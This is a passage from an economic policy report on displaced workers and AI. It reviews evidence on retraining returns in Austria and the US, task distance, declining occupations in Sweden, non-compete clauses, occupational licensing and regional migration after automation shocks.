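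The extra benefit for people from routine occupations shrank over the period. About half of the decline for men came from less effective courses and half from a change in caseworkers' priorities, which explained almost all of the decline for women. By 2014 caseworkers were sending men from the more routine occupations on courses at a rate only about 11% higher than men from less routine ones. If nothing had changed since 2000, training would have shortened the job search by up to three percentage points more for men and four for women. The published version of the study, *Automation, unemployment, and the role of labor market training* (Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer, 2021), also reports the decline.

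A country could reverse much of that decline by training people from threatened occupations sooner. But the Austrian data don't record what the courses taught or which occupations people entered, so it's unclear whether a cashier who found work had left routine work or returned to it. Workers with little education, who are more at risk from automation, also gained the least from training.

### American trainees from AI-exposed occupations

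American records do show some workers' occupations before and after training. Hyman and colleagues used them to examine people who left WIOA or its predecessor between 2012 and 2023. They paired trainees with people who had received only job-search help. Both members of a pair had left their programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. Among people who met these conditions, the researchers chose the closest match on age, sex, education, location and other details. They did not match on earlier earnings, but the two groups had earned about the same in the three quarters before they enrolled, which is some reassurance that they were alike.

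The main exposure score dates from 2017 and runs from 1 to 5. It averages seven people's ratings of each occupation's tasks on 23 questions about how well a machine-learning system could do them. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median. Most scores are close to 3.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so many occupations above the median hardly differ from those below it. A second score measures the share of tasks that a large language model could speed up by at least half. Tasks that would need additional software count for half as much.

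Trainees' most common former occupations in the highly exposed group included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, and most had not been programmers or lawyers. Movers, packers and industrial truck drivers were among the least exposed, according to the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025). Across both groups, trainees had earned about $40,000 a year. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, told the Gazette that the trainees could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office, and warned against applying the results to workers in general.

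In the August 2025 version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues found that highly exposed workers who trained earned about $1,470 (14%) more a quarter than the workers they were matched with. That gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. People who trained for a highly exposed occupation gained $1,039, 29% less than the average for all highly exposed trainees.

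The 29% figure is better evidence against moving from one vulnerable occupation to another than against learning to use AI. The study calls any occupation that is highly exposed to AI "AI-intensive", including office clerk, whether or not anyone in it uses AI. A cashier who takes a course in office administration therefore counts as retraining for AI-intensive work.

A revised version of the paper extends the data to 2024. Hyman and colleagues now estimate that the return to retraining for highly exposed workers rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 by 2022–2024. Workers from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

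### Two retrainability indices

The study's AI Retrainability Index ranks occupations by how well their former workers move into more exposed jobs. In simplified notation, the score for occupation i is

AIR_i = Σ_j w_ij × ΔS_ij × M(Δy_ij)

ΔS_ij is how much the exposure of trainees' work changes when they move from occupation i to occupation j, compared with the change for their matches. Δy_ij is their gain in earnings over those matches, and w_ij is a weight based on how many trainees make the move. M rescales the earnings gains so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The table shows four invented moves by displaced clerks, without the weights.

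| Move | Change in exposure | Rescaled earnings gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed job, much better pay | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| More exposed job, worse pay | +1 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Less exposed job, worse pay | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Less exposed job, much better pay | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The clerk who becomes a well-paid nurse has the lowest score of the four, although the study's results suggest this is the best kind of move. A low score therefore does not mean an occupation's workers are hard to retrain. Only three broad groups had positive scores: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. Paralegals were the largest occupation in the legal group.

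Hyman and colleagues separately estimated that 25% to 40% of detailed occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that their workers typically moved to jobs with higher pay and higher exposure, and they consider this share large. Among individual trainees, 26 to 28% had higher pay and higher exposure than their match, using the 2017 score. But 25% would do so by chance if trainees and matches were equally likely to come out ahead on each measure and the two measures were unrelated. The figures are therefore weak evidence of a special capacity to retrain for exposed work.

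*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programmes, mostly for job-search help. It uses a second index with almost the same name, the Retrainability Index, which gives half its weight to the change in pay and a quarter each to reductions in routine mental and routine manual work. Routine mental work also tends to have high AI exposure, so a clerk's move from an office to a hospital ward could raise this index and lower the first.

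Jacobs and Canedo found little movement away from routine work. Among participants with adequate records, about 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Among those who trained, 76% earned more than before, but only 39% moved to a job with less routine mental work and 29% to one with less routine manual work. After training, 16% drove heavy trucks, the most common occupation, and about 10% were registered or practical nurses.

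Jacobs and Canedy compare people mainly with their own past, so the rise in pay does not measure the effect of training. Trainees often enrol after their earnings have fallen and would have recovered some of them anyway. They had also earned about half as much as other participants, so an ordinary job could raise their pay considerably. Apprenticeships had one of the best records: 71% of apprentices improved their score, compared with 58% of people who received no training. But employers have usually chosen their apprentices before the programme begins, so selection may explain part of the difference.

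### How far to trust the American returns

The August 2025 results use 108,215 of the 1.67 million periods of training in the data, or about 6.5%. The share is this small mostly because so many records lacked complete occupation codes. Hyman and colleagues found that workers in states with and without codes were similar. But Jacobs and Canedy suspect that places with better records also run better programmes, in which case similar workers could do worse elsewhere. The estimated return is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole.

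The study also kept only people who had earnings in all six quarters observed, three before the programme and three after. This rule could understate or overstate the gain from training. Suppose 80 of 100 trainees find work at $10,000 a quarter, and 70 of 100 matched comparison workers find work at $8,500. The gain is $1,500 among people with jobs, but $2,050 when everyone is included, because trainees then average $8,000 and comparison workers $5,950. If only 60 trainees had found work, the gain for everyone would be $50.

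Hyman and colleagues report nearly identical returns without the earnings rule, which suggests that the bias is small. But their main analysis also requires an occupation code in every quarter, which people without a job don't have. The check is convincing only if it dropped that requirement too.

Nine months of follow-up is too short to show whether the gains last. Card and colleagues found that training usually has a larger effect in the second year than in the first, so the estimate could be too low. But the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance had disappeared by the tenth year, and projecting a quarterly gain over a whole career would exaggerate the benefit. The quarterly figure also leaves out earnings lost during the course. A worker who gives up $20,000 over two quarters would need nearly seven quarters to earn it back at a gain of $2,900 a quarter, or almost fourteen at $1,470,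 before counting the cost of teaching.

The strong labour market is the most serious reason for doubt. In the 2025 version, gains in every group came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. If so, the same course would help less in a slump, when the largest number of displaced workers would need it. Card and colleagues, however, found that programmes tend to do better in recessions. The two findings may be compatible, since some people who finished a course in the tight market after the pandemic had enrolled while jobs were scarce, and the earlier research found that this sequence was the most favourable.

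A tight labour market may also change who is in the comparison group. When jobs are plentiful, people who still need job-search help may have difficulties that the records do not show, while caseworkers continue to choose trainees who seem able to finish. The estimated return to training would then rise even if courses were no better. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of participants whose index score improved fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023. Since about 95% of participants did not train, the fall mostly reflects people like those in the comparison group. The records do not show whether these people faced a worse job market or had more difficulties to begin with.

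The revised results count somewhat against a purely cyclical explanation. A general shortage of staff should have raised returns for everyone, but workers from less exposed occupations already had high returns before the shortage. Still, a shortage could have helped former cashiers and clerks most, because hospitals and haulage firms might otherwise have turned them away. Training probably helped exposed workers in 2022–2024, but a return of $3,000 a quarter is too optimistic a forecast for a recession.

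Differences between groups are more reliable than the returns themselves if selection bias shifts both groups' estimates by the same dollar amount, because the bias then cancels out. Percentage differences are less reliable. If selection accounted for $500 of each estimate, the gap between $1,470 and $1,039 would still be $431, but the penalty would be 44% instead of 29%. The bias may also differ between groups, because people choose their own target occupation.

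### Whether there will be jobs to retrain for

If the benefit of retraining comes from leaving AI-exposed work, it depends on a supply of jobs that AI will not soon take over. The record of earlier programmes is not encouraging. Congress created the training programme under the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 to protect people from automation. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) describes how men in the programme typically trained as machine shop workers, car mechanics and welders, and women for clerical jobs. Robots and computers later took over much of the welding and clerical work that many of them had trained to do.

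A retrained worker's new occupation does not have to last for ever. A woman who learned typing at 45 in 1965 would probably have retired before computers reached most offices. But AI may affect the new job within a few years, and Jacobs argues that organisers of retraining already struggle to predict which jobs employers will offer. Exposure scores are a poor substitute for such predictions, because they describe what software could do, not what firms will buy. A low score for truck driving, for example, does not account for self-driving trucks if the raters considered only software that handles text.

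The choice of measure can also determine who gets help. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) simulates a $10 billion retraining fund. If the money is allocated by how often occupations appear in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, about $3.9 billion goes to well-paid, highly educated occupations. If it is allocated by the number of people employed, that $3.9 billion goes instead to occupations with middling pay. People who use a chatbot heavily at work are not necessarily the ones it will replace, so allocating the fund by Claude use could direct a large part of it to workers who are gaining from AI.

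Even if some occupations are safe from automation, they may not offer enough good jobs. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, Jacobs cites research by David Deming and colleagues showing that about 40% of WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs, particularly in health care. Some of the most common of these jobs, such as nursing assistant, pay less than $25,000 a year. A clerk who used to earn $45,000 would lose more than $20,000 a year by taking such a job, even if AI never replaces nursing assistants.

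People who switch occupations also compete with those already there, as Koca (2025) points out in a model of AI's effect on wages. Existing evaluations provide little evidence on this because current programmes are small. About 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) count 6.1 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative roles, who combine high AI exposure with few resources for coping with job loss. If one in ten of them lost their jobs and retrained in the same year, that would add 610,000 trainees, many of them heading for the same few occupations. The returns that Hyman and colleagues measured when far fewer people were training would no longer be a good guide to what these trainees could expect.

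A common argument is that technology has never made work run out. The economist David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* cites a US commission's 1966 conclusion that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". AI could follow the same pattern if cheaper production and new tasks create enough demand for labour, but Green, writing for the OECD, notes that in theory the net effect on employment could be positive or negative.

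Jacobs accepts that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, but doubts that the same must be true of systems that can take over most mental work, especially if they do so quickly. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how wide a range of work AI will be able to do and how fast firms will adopt it. The historical record is somewhat reassuring about the total number of jobs, but much less so about whether a 50-year-old clerk can move into one of the new ones before retirement.

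So far, displaced workers in the United States have other jobs to move into. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread job displacement in payroll data up to June 2026. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI since late 2022, although official projections to 2034 show slower job growth in the more exposed occupations.

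Brynjolfsson and colleagues now estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations has fallen 19% behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, and they still find no comparable gap for experienced workers. A 45-year-old who has just retrained is also a beginner in the new occupation. If employers are cutting junior posts because AI can do beginners' work, older trainees may have the same trouble as graduates. The study groups workers in its payroll data by age, so it cannot test this, but the possibility is another reason to be wary of courses that lead to exposed occupations.

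California's employment department launched a tracker of AI-related unemployment in July 2026 to help officials see earlier where to offer retraining and job-search help, according to Allwork.Space's *California Launches First State AI Unemployment Tracker To Monitor Workforce Disruption* (2026). In its project *AI and the Future of Work*, the California Policy Lab plans to measure trainees' employment and earnings before and after state programmes, and to check whether their new jobs use AI. To find out what the training itself achieves, the researchers will need to follow similar people who did not train, preferably through a period when jobs are harder to find than in 2022.

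## Moving to another occupation or industry

Most displaced workers look for another job without retraining first, and the pay they can get depends largely on how much of their knowledge the next employer can use. Suppose a claims clerk earns $50,000. Anyone with the same schooling could earn $32,000 in a first job. General office skills add $6,000, knowledge of insurance $8,000, and knowledge of the employer's own systems $4,000. A clerk who moves to a rival insurer loses only the $4,000, or 8%. A payroll job at a hospital would pay $38,000, a loss of 24%, and a warehouse job $32,000, a loss of 36%.

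Actual salaries don't divide so neatly, and some of the loss comes from moving to a firm that pays everyone less. But the example shows why displacement by technology can be worse than other kinds. If one insurer fails because of bad management, its rivals may still want its clerks. But if software has replaced the clerks, the rivals will probably buy the same software, and the clerks can no longer limit their loss of pay by taking the same job at another insurer.

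### Task distance

Task distance measures how different the tasks or skills of two occupations are. Researchers start from a database that scores each occupation on a list of tasks, such as the US government's O*NET. One common formula for the distance between occupations i and j is

d_ij = 1 − Σ_k a_ik a_jk / √(Σ_k a_ik² × Σ_k a_jk²)

Here a_ik is the importance of task k in occupation i. The distance is 0 if the two occupations combine their tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common. The table applies the formula to two possible moves for the claims clerk, with invented scores from 0 to 10.

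| Task | Claims clerk | Payroll clerk | Nursing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling records | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Dealing with people | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Working with figures | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Physical work | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Distance from claims clerk | 0 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

For the payroll job, multiplying the two clerks' scores and adding the products gives 8×8 + 6×3 + 5×7 + 1×1 = 118. The squared scores add up to 126 for the claims clerk and 123 for the payroll clerk, and the square root of 126 × 123 is about 124.5. Dividing 118 by 124.5 gives 0.95, so the distance is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The same steps give 0.42 for the nursing assistant.

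The payroll job involves tasks similar to the clerk's current ones, so the clerk could probably learn it quickly and keep more of the old salary. But software that can process claims can probably process payrolls too. The nursing job involves very different tasks, which makes it harder to move into but also safer from AI. Task distance therefore helps predict how much retraining and lost pay a move will involve at first, but not how long the new job will last.

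The formula has other limitations. It compares only the proportions of task scores, so it puts a junior post at distance 0 from a senior one if every task scores half as much in the junior post. It also gives the same distance in both directions, although a nurse can start work as a nursing assistant much sooner than an assistant can qualify as a nurse. A short distance is also of little use to a worker if no employer nearby is hiring for the similar job.

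### Counting moves between jobs

The occupational mobility rate is the share of people in work at two dates, usually a year apart, whose occupation has changed. It depends heavily on how finely statisticians divide occupations. A move from claims clerk to payroll clerk counts if the two jobs have separate codes, but not if both are coded as "clerical workers". Coding errors can also inflate the rate. If 3% of workers really change occupation in a year, and survey staff mistakenly give a new code to 5% of the rest, the measured rate is nearly 8% and most of the recorded moves are errors.

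The job-to-job rate is the share of employed people who move to a new employer with little or no gap between jobs. In chapter 5 of the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, Andrews, Garnero and Holttinen put it at close to 10% a year. Most people who change employer this way have not been displaced, and a displaced worker who spends six months searching may not appear in the rate.

A high rate of job mobility can be a good or bad sign for workers. Suppose 10% of employees change employer each year in each of two countries. In one, most leave because another firm has offered more money. In the other, most leave because their employer is about to close, and they accept lower pay to avoid unemployment. Telling these cases apart requires data on why people left and how their pay changed. A low rate is also ambiguous, since people may stay because they are content or because they have nowhere to go.

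A long decline in voluntary job moves is usually a bad sign for pay, because workers get many of their raises by changing employer or threatening to. Andrews and colleagues cite an estimate by Niklas Engbom and others that the long-run fall in job-to-job moves has slowed US wage growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

### When the old occupation asks for new skills

A displaced worker can lose pay even if the old occupation is still hiring, because the new vacancies may demand skills that the old job did not. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skill requirements in nearly all online job advertisements in the United States to estimate how much technology had changed each occupation. They conclude that technological change accounts for 45% of the drop in earnings after job loss.

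By this account, workers who lack the new skills move to occupations that still use their old skills but pay less for them. A draughtsman who draws well by hand but cannot use design software might become a site labourer. The change of occupation is then more a symptom of the loss of earnings than its cause, and persuading such workers to stay in their field would not help unless they also learned the new skills. A short course might let some of them return to their old occupation and would cost far less than qualifying for a new one, but an estimate of what causes the loss does not show that such courses work.

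The 45% is a share of lost earnings, and does not mean that technology caused 45% of layoffs. Someone whose employer went bankrupt for unrelated reasons can still find that their occupation now requires skills they lack. The 45% also cannot be added to the share of wage losses that Bertheau and colleagues attribute to lower-paying firms in Europe, because a worker may end up at a lower-paying firm for lack of the new skills that better-paying firms require.

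### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Studies of displaced workers start with people who have already lost a job. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) follows Swedish workers for almost three decades to find out what happens to everyone in a shrinking occupation, including those who are never laid off.

"Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline" first compared the 1986 and 2018 editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a US government guide to careers, to find occupations in which American employment had fallen by at least 25%. It also used the handbook to check whether technology was a likely cause and what forecasters had expected at the time. It then used Swedish population records to find people who worked in those occupations in 1985, and compared their earnings from 1986 to 2013 with those of other workers of the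 same sex and of similar age, education, income and location. After adjustment for these characteristics, the two groups also had similar test scores and family backgrounds, so selection bias is unlikely to explain much of the result.

Employment in the declining occupations ended up roughly 18% to 33% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in other occupations. Yet the people who started out in them lost only about 5% of their total earnings over the period, and about 2% compared with workers in similar occupations and industries. Over 28 years, that equals roughly 6 to 18 months' pay. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time and retraining for just under a tenth. Some workers who were already middle-aged in 1985 also retired slightly earlier.

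These small losses are relative to workers in other occupations, who probably gained from new technology, so they overstate the harm to workers in declining occupations. Median pay in Sweden grew by about 1.8% a year after inflation, so a typist could fall 5% behind other workers and still be much better off than in 1985.

The average loss is far lower than after a mass layoff, mainly because it includes people who kept their jobs or chose when to leave. Workers in declining occupations were much less likely than others to be in the same occupation in 2013. Sweden's heavy spending on active labour market policy may also have helped. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though measured less precisely, so Swedish policy cannot be the whole explanation.

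#### Why the lowest-paid lost most

People who were in the bottom third of their occupation's pay in 1985 lost 8% to 11% of their earnings, or between two and three years' pay. Simple economic theory predicts the opposite, that the best workers in an occupation lose more than the worst. Edin and colleagues give the example of typists who could become cashiers. The worst typists lose little by switching, because they would have earned only a little less as cashiers in the first place. The best typists have more to lose, because few of them would also be among the best cashiers.

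That prediction assumes that workers can switch occupations easily. If it takes time to find a job in the new occupation, and people who are good at the new job find one sooner, weaker workers may put off moving while their pay falls. Some then lose their jobs and have to switch at a worse time. This version of the model fits the Swedish data better. The lowest earners in an occupation, and possibly the highest, were more likely to leave it than those in the middle, presumably because the lowest earners were forced out and the highest had good offers elsewhere. Help for workers in a shrinking occupation would therefore do the most good if it went first to the lowest paid, before they lose their jobs.

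This reassuring average may apply less to AI if jobs disappear faster, because the occupations in the Swedish study had decades to shrink. If 3% of an occupation's workers retire or quit each year and are not replaced, employers could cut the occupation by a quarter in just under ten years without dismissing anyone. If they made the same cut in two years, departures would cover only about 6 of the 25 percentage points, and employers would have to make the other 19 through dismissals.

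### Telephone operators and German factory workers

The automation of telephone operation in the US was faster and did more harm to the people already in the job. In the early twentieth century, many young American women worked as telephone operators. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network, which eliminated most of the jobs in the exchanges it converted. Because cities switched over at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare young women in cities that had already converted with those in cities that still needed operators.

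Women who came of age after their city's telephone exchange was mechanized were as likely to have a job as earlier generations. Fewer became operators, but more found clerical work or lower-skilled service jobs, including some new kinds of work. Feigenbaum and Gross, who used family trees to help link individual women's census records, found that women already working as operators did worse. A decade later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

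When telephone operation was automated, the jobs that replaced it went mostly to people who had never been operators. Counting only the number of young women in work would therefore not have shown the harm to operators who lost their jobs.

Chapter 3 of the *Employment Outlook 2026*, by Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues, summarises a 2021 study by Wolfgang Dauth and others that compared German regions by their exposure to industrial robots. Manufacturing employment fell in the more exposed regions, but growth in services made up for it, so total employment did not fall. Many workers who already had factory jobs moved to different roles at the same firm, while most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour market, who could no longer expect the factory jobs that older workers had kept.

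Displaced workers who move to another job within the same firm keep their knowledge of that employer and do not have to search for work. Freund and Mann, who study how AI may affect earnings, argue that automation has historically changed the tasks within jobs long before it eliminated the jobs. If so, mobility statistics leave out much of the adjustment, because a welder who becomes a robot technician in the same plant has not changed employer and may not get a new occupation code.

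Barreto and colleagues suggest that vocational training, promotion from within and cooperation between employers and worker representatives may have made such moves easier in Germany. In the United States, by contrast, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that employment and wages fell in commuting zones more exposed to robots. But the two countries also differ in what their factories make and export, so the comparison does not prove that training or cooperation caused the different outcomes.

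Early evidence on AI shows fewer openings for beginners and little change for experienced staff, which looks more like the German pattern than what happened at the telephone exchanges. But the German result depended on employers having other work for their staff. A car plant with growing sales can provide that more easily than an office whose entire output AI can produce.

### How a region can recover when its displaced workers do not

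Barreto and colleagues looked across whole economies for the pattern found among telephone operators, using linked employer-employee data from 14 OECD countries between 2000 and 2022. These data come from tax, social security or similar records that identify both the worker and the employer, so researchers can follow one person from a furniture factory to unemployment and then to a shop, and can also see which firms are growing. Ordinary regional statistics would show only one fewer job in furniture and one more in retail.

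To measure a region's exposure to import competition, they combined the local mix of industries with what happened to each industry nationally:

X_r = Σ_j s_rj × g_j

s_rj is industry j's share of employment in region r at the start, and g_j is the rise in the share of national demand that imports from China and from central and eastern Europe met between 2000 and 2007. Suppose that share rose by 30 percentage points in furniture and not at all elsewhere. A region with 20% of its jobs in furniture would score 6, and one with 2% would score 0.6. For digital technology, g_j is instead the number of patents from 2012 to 2021 whose descriptions resemble the work of the industry.

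The table shows how a region whose exposure to imports was one standard deviation above average had changed by 2018. Each figure is in percentage points of the region's original working-age population.

| | Manufacturing jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe (9 countries) | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Germany | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| United States | −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 |

The US figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. The loss equals roughly 10% of manufacturing jobs in western Europe and 14% in the United States. In Germany, new jobs outside manufacturing made up for the loss from the beginning. They did so in the United States in 2013 and in western Europe as a whole in 2015, but had still not done so in Canada by 2018.

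These totals don't show who got the new jobs. In a western European region with 100,000 people of working age, one standard deviation more exposure means 500 fewer factory jobs and 700 more jobs in other industries. Barreto and colleagues estimate that factory workers moving to other local industries account for only about 60 of the 500, after subtracting people who moved in the opposite direction. Another 65 or so reflect movement between regions. The remaining 375 come from people leaving employment or reaching retirement age, and from young people who never entered manufacturing.

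The researchers compared what people were doing at the start and years later, so a factory worker who was unemployed for two years and then found a warehouse job still counts as having moved to another sector. Slow job searches therefore don't explain the low figure. The figure leaves out moves within manufacturing, such as from textiles to food, which may be among the easier ones. The records also cover only employees in the same country, so some people who appear to have left work had become self-employed or gone abroad.

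Many of the new jobs were in health, education, finance and business services, which often require qualifications that factory workers lack. Young people leaving education took a large share of the new jobs, as did migrants to western Europe from countries that had recently joined the EU. In the United States, retirement and the arrival of new workers accounted for 65% of the decline in manufacturing employment. US register data suggest that better-paid factory workers were more likely to move to another industry and lost less in earnings.

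Digital technology had a similar effect, although the estimates cover only 2012 to 2017. In both Europe and the United States, a region one standard deviation more exposed to it gained jobs equal to about 0.4% of its working-age population. Most of the gain came from people who had not been working, particularly those just out of education. Where the new technologies mainly affected routine manual work, such jobs declined, except in Germany. The decline came entirely from people leaving employment, not from moves to other regions. This part of the study compares occupations and does not track moves between industries, so it cannot show how many routine workers found a different kind of job nearby.

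All these estimates compare more exposed regions with less exposed ones in the same country, so they cannot be used to determine whether technology raised or lowered national employment. They also predate current AI, which affects regions specialising in finance and information technology more than factory towns. Office workers in large cities may have more employers within reach than furniture makers in a small town. But if new graduates again take most of the new jobs, a recovery in a city's total employment would be little evidence of how its former clerks fared.

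### Occupational licences

Some barriers between occupations come from law and contracts, and governments can change them. An occupational licence is legal permission to do a job, usually granted to people who complete an approved course and pass an exam. The claims clerk could start in payroll next week but would need years of study to become a nurse. Licences protect patients and customers from incompetent work and existing licence holders from competition.

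Barreto and colleagues recommend that regions recognise each other's licences more widely. That would help a displaced nurse who wants to work in another state or province, but not a clerk who wants to enter nursing. To make entry easier, a government could let people with relevant experience take the exam without repeating the whole course, or stop requiring licences for occupations in which mistakes do little harm. Either reform would help most where the licence is the main obstacle, but displaced workers would still need training for work that takes years to learn.

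### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause is a term in an employment contract that bars a worker from joining or starting a competing firm for some time after leaving. It therefore blocks the moves in which workers would lose the least pay. A claims clerk with such a clause could take a warehouse job at $32,000 but not a job with a rival insurer at $46,000. Some countries restrict employers from enforcing a clause against workers they have dismissed, but others allow it, so displaced workers there can be barred from the best alternative jobs.

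Andrews and colleagues used surveys of 6,112 employers in 15 countries and 31,762 employees in 14 of them to estimate how common non-compete clauses are. Based on the employers' answers, about a fifth of private-sector employees definitely have one. Including those who "probably" have one raises the share to a third, which is the figure in the OECD's summary. Employees were less certain; 15% were sure they had a clause and another 21% thought they did.

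Employers usually justify non-compete clauses as a way to protect trade secrets and investment in training. But between 11% and 27% of employees with no access to confidential information have one, depending on whether uncertain answers are counted. Among the lowest-paid tenth of workers, the share is between 12% and 26%. Nearly a third of the firms that use non-competes put them in every employee's contract.

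Just over 5% of all employees said that a non-compete clause had at some point stopped them from changing jobs. Andrews and colleagues consider this large compared with the roughly 10% of employees who move from one job to another each year. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers a whole career and the second covers a single year. Neither figure includes people who never applied to a competitor because they assumed they couldn't.

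#### What happens when governments restrict them

Workers who sign non-compete clauses often earn more than those who don't, because firms use the clauses most for managers and specialists. Changes in the law are therefore better evidence of the clauses' effects. Andrews and colleagues review studies of US states, which find that restricting non-competes raises wages by around 3% to 4% on average and substantially increases job changes. After Austria banned non-competes for low-paid employees in 2006, more of these workers moved to better-paid jobs. Dutch reforms in 2015 also raised wages and mobility, particularly at firms that rely on software, research and other intangible assets.

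An experiment with short-term contractors in finance had similar results. Bo Cowgill and others randomly included a non-compete clause in some of about 14,000 job offers. The clause reduced later work for competing firms by 57%, even though many people had not read it. Those who signed were paid 4% to 8% less. In a related experiment, removing the clauses did not lead people to disclose more sensitive information. Bans on non-competes in US states have not led to more lawsuits over trade secrets either.

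The case against non-compete clauses is weaker for highly educated workers. One American study found that signing one was associated with slower wage growth for workers with little education but faster growth for highly educated workers, possibly because firms invested more in training them. This is an argument for banning the clauses below a certain salary, as Austria and Belgium do, and judging the rest case by case.

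The benefit to displaced workers would probably be uneven. A 3% to 4% rise in average wages is small compared with losing a quarter of former earnings, but the average includes many people who aren't bound by a noncompete clause. An engineer who loses a job at one software company and can now join another might avoid most of the loss. A clerk whose whole industry has automated would gain nothing, because competitors no longer need clerks either.

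Changing the law may not be enough either. Non-competes are unconstitutional in Mexico, yet Mexican employees report having them. Across the countries surveyed, people whose non-compete would probably fail in court were more likely than others to say that they would turn down a job offer that violated it. Employers face no penalty for including a clause that the law does not allow, except in Spain, Ontario and some US states.

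## Moving to another region

A worker whose occupation survives but has few openings nearby can look for the same job in another region. Economists long expected that enough people would move to repair most of the damage when a region lost jobs. The best-known evidence is *Regional Evolutions* (1992), a study of American states by Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz. It found that unemployment returned to normal five to seven years after a state lost jobs, mainly because people left rather than because new employers arrived.

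A region with 70,000 jobs and 100,000 people of working age has an employment rate of 70%. If 3,500 jobs disappear, the rate falls to 66.5%. It returns to 70% once the working-age population falls to 95,000, because 66,500 is 70% of 95,000. In practice the population would have to fall further, because people who leave stop spending money in local shops, which reduces the number of jobs again.

The calculation is the same whether the missing 5,000 people are displaced workers, graduates leaving for better pay, or outsiders who decide not to come. To benefit themselves, displaced workers have to learn of vacancies elsewhere and pay for a deposit and a removal van just after losing their income. An employer in the new region then has to choose them over local applicants. If each of these three obstacles stops half of the workers who reach it, only one in eight ends up with a job in another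 region.

### Migration rates and responses to a shock

The internal migration rate is the share of a population that changes region in a given period, usually a year. Statisticians count moves using population registers, censuses and surveys. In the United States, they also compare the addresses on successive tax returns. Tax records miss people who do not file a return, probably including some of the long-term unemployed. Some indices of countries' readiness for AI instead use executives' opinions of how mobile workers are.

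The migration rate depends on the size of the regions used to measure it. A move between two counties in the same commuting zone counts as migration in county figures but not in commuting-zone figures. Between 1992 and 2015, the US rate fell by 1.9 percentage points for counties and 0.8 points for commuting zones (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022, *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*). Net migration, arrivals minus departures, can be close to zero even where thousands of people come and go every year.

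None of these figures shows how migration responds when a region loses jobs. One way to measure the response is

e = percentage change in population ÷ percentage change in employment

where both changes are those that the shock caused. If a shock cuts employment by 4% and the population by 2%, e is 0.5. A country where 5% of people move each year can have a response close to zero if most of them are students and pensioners. A country where only 2% move can have a strong response if many of them are leaving places that have just lost jobs.

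### Robots, Chinese imports and 722 commuting zones

Faber and colleagues compared the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States between 1990 and 2015. They wanted to know how migration responded to industrial robots and to Chinese imports, both of which removed factory jobs. Like Barreto and colleagues in their study of import competition, they combined each place's mix of industries with national changes in those industries. In simplified notation, the exposure of zone c to robots is

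X_c = Σ_i s_ci × (ΔR_i − g_i R_i) / L_i

s_ci is industry i's share of jobs in the zone. R_i is the number of robots the industry already uses nationally, ΔR_i is the number it adds, g_i is the growth of its output, and L_i is its workforce in thousands. Subtracting g_i R_i removes the robots that the industry would have bought simply because it was growing.

For example, an industry with a million workers and 10,000 robots adds 6,000 robots while its output grows by 10%. Output growth accounts for 1,000 of the new robots, which leaves 5,000, or 5 per 1,000 workers. A zone with 20% of its jobs in that industry and no new robots in any other industry scores 1.

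A slump in American car towns could change how many robots carmakers buy, so the researchers predicted each zone's exposure to robots from its industries in 1970 and robot adoption in five European countries. They predicted exposure to Chinese imports from the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. They also adjusted for population trends before 1990, which halved the estimated effect of robots on population.

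| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing employment, per decade | −1.4% | −5.4% |
| Employment outside manufacturing | Clear fall | No fall, possibly a rise |
| Growth of working-age population, per decade | −0.56 points | No clear effect |
| Number of people moving in | −1.8% | No clear effect |
| House prices | −2.6% | No clear effect |

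Robots slowed local population growth by discouraging people from moving in. Residents did not leave in greater numbers, and fewer moved to places less than 300 miles away. Faber and colleagues calculate that each robot reduced arrivals by almost four working-age people, or about 730,000 in total for the nearly 190,000 robots installed between 1993 and 2015. They warn against taking these totals literally, because the calculation ignores knock-on effects across the wider economy.

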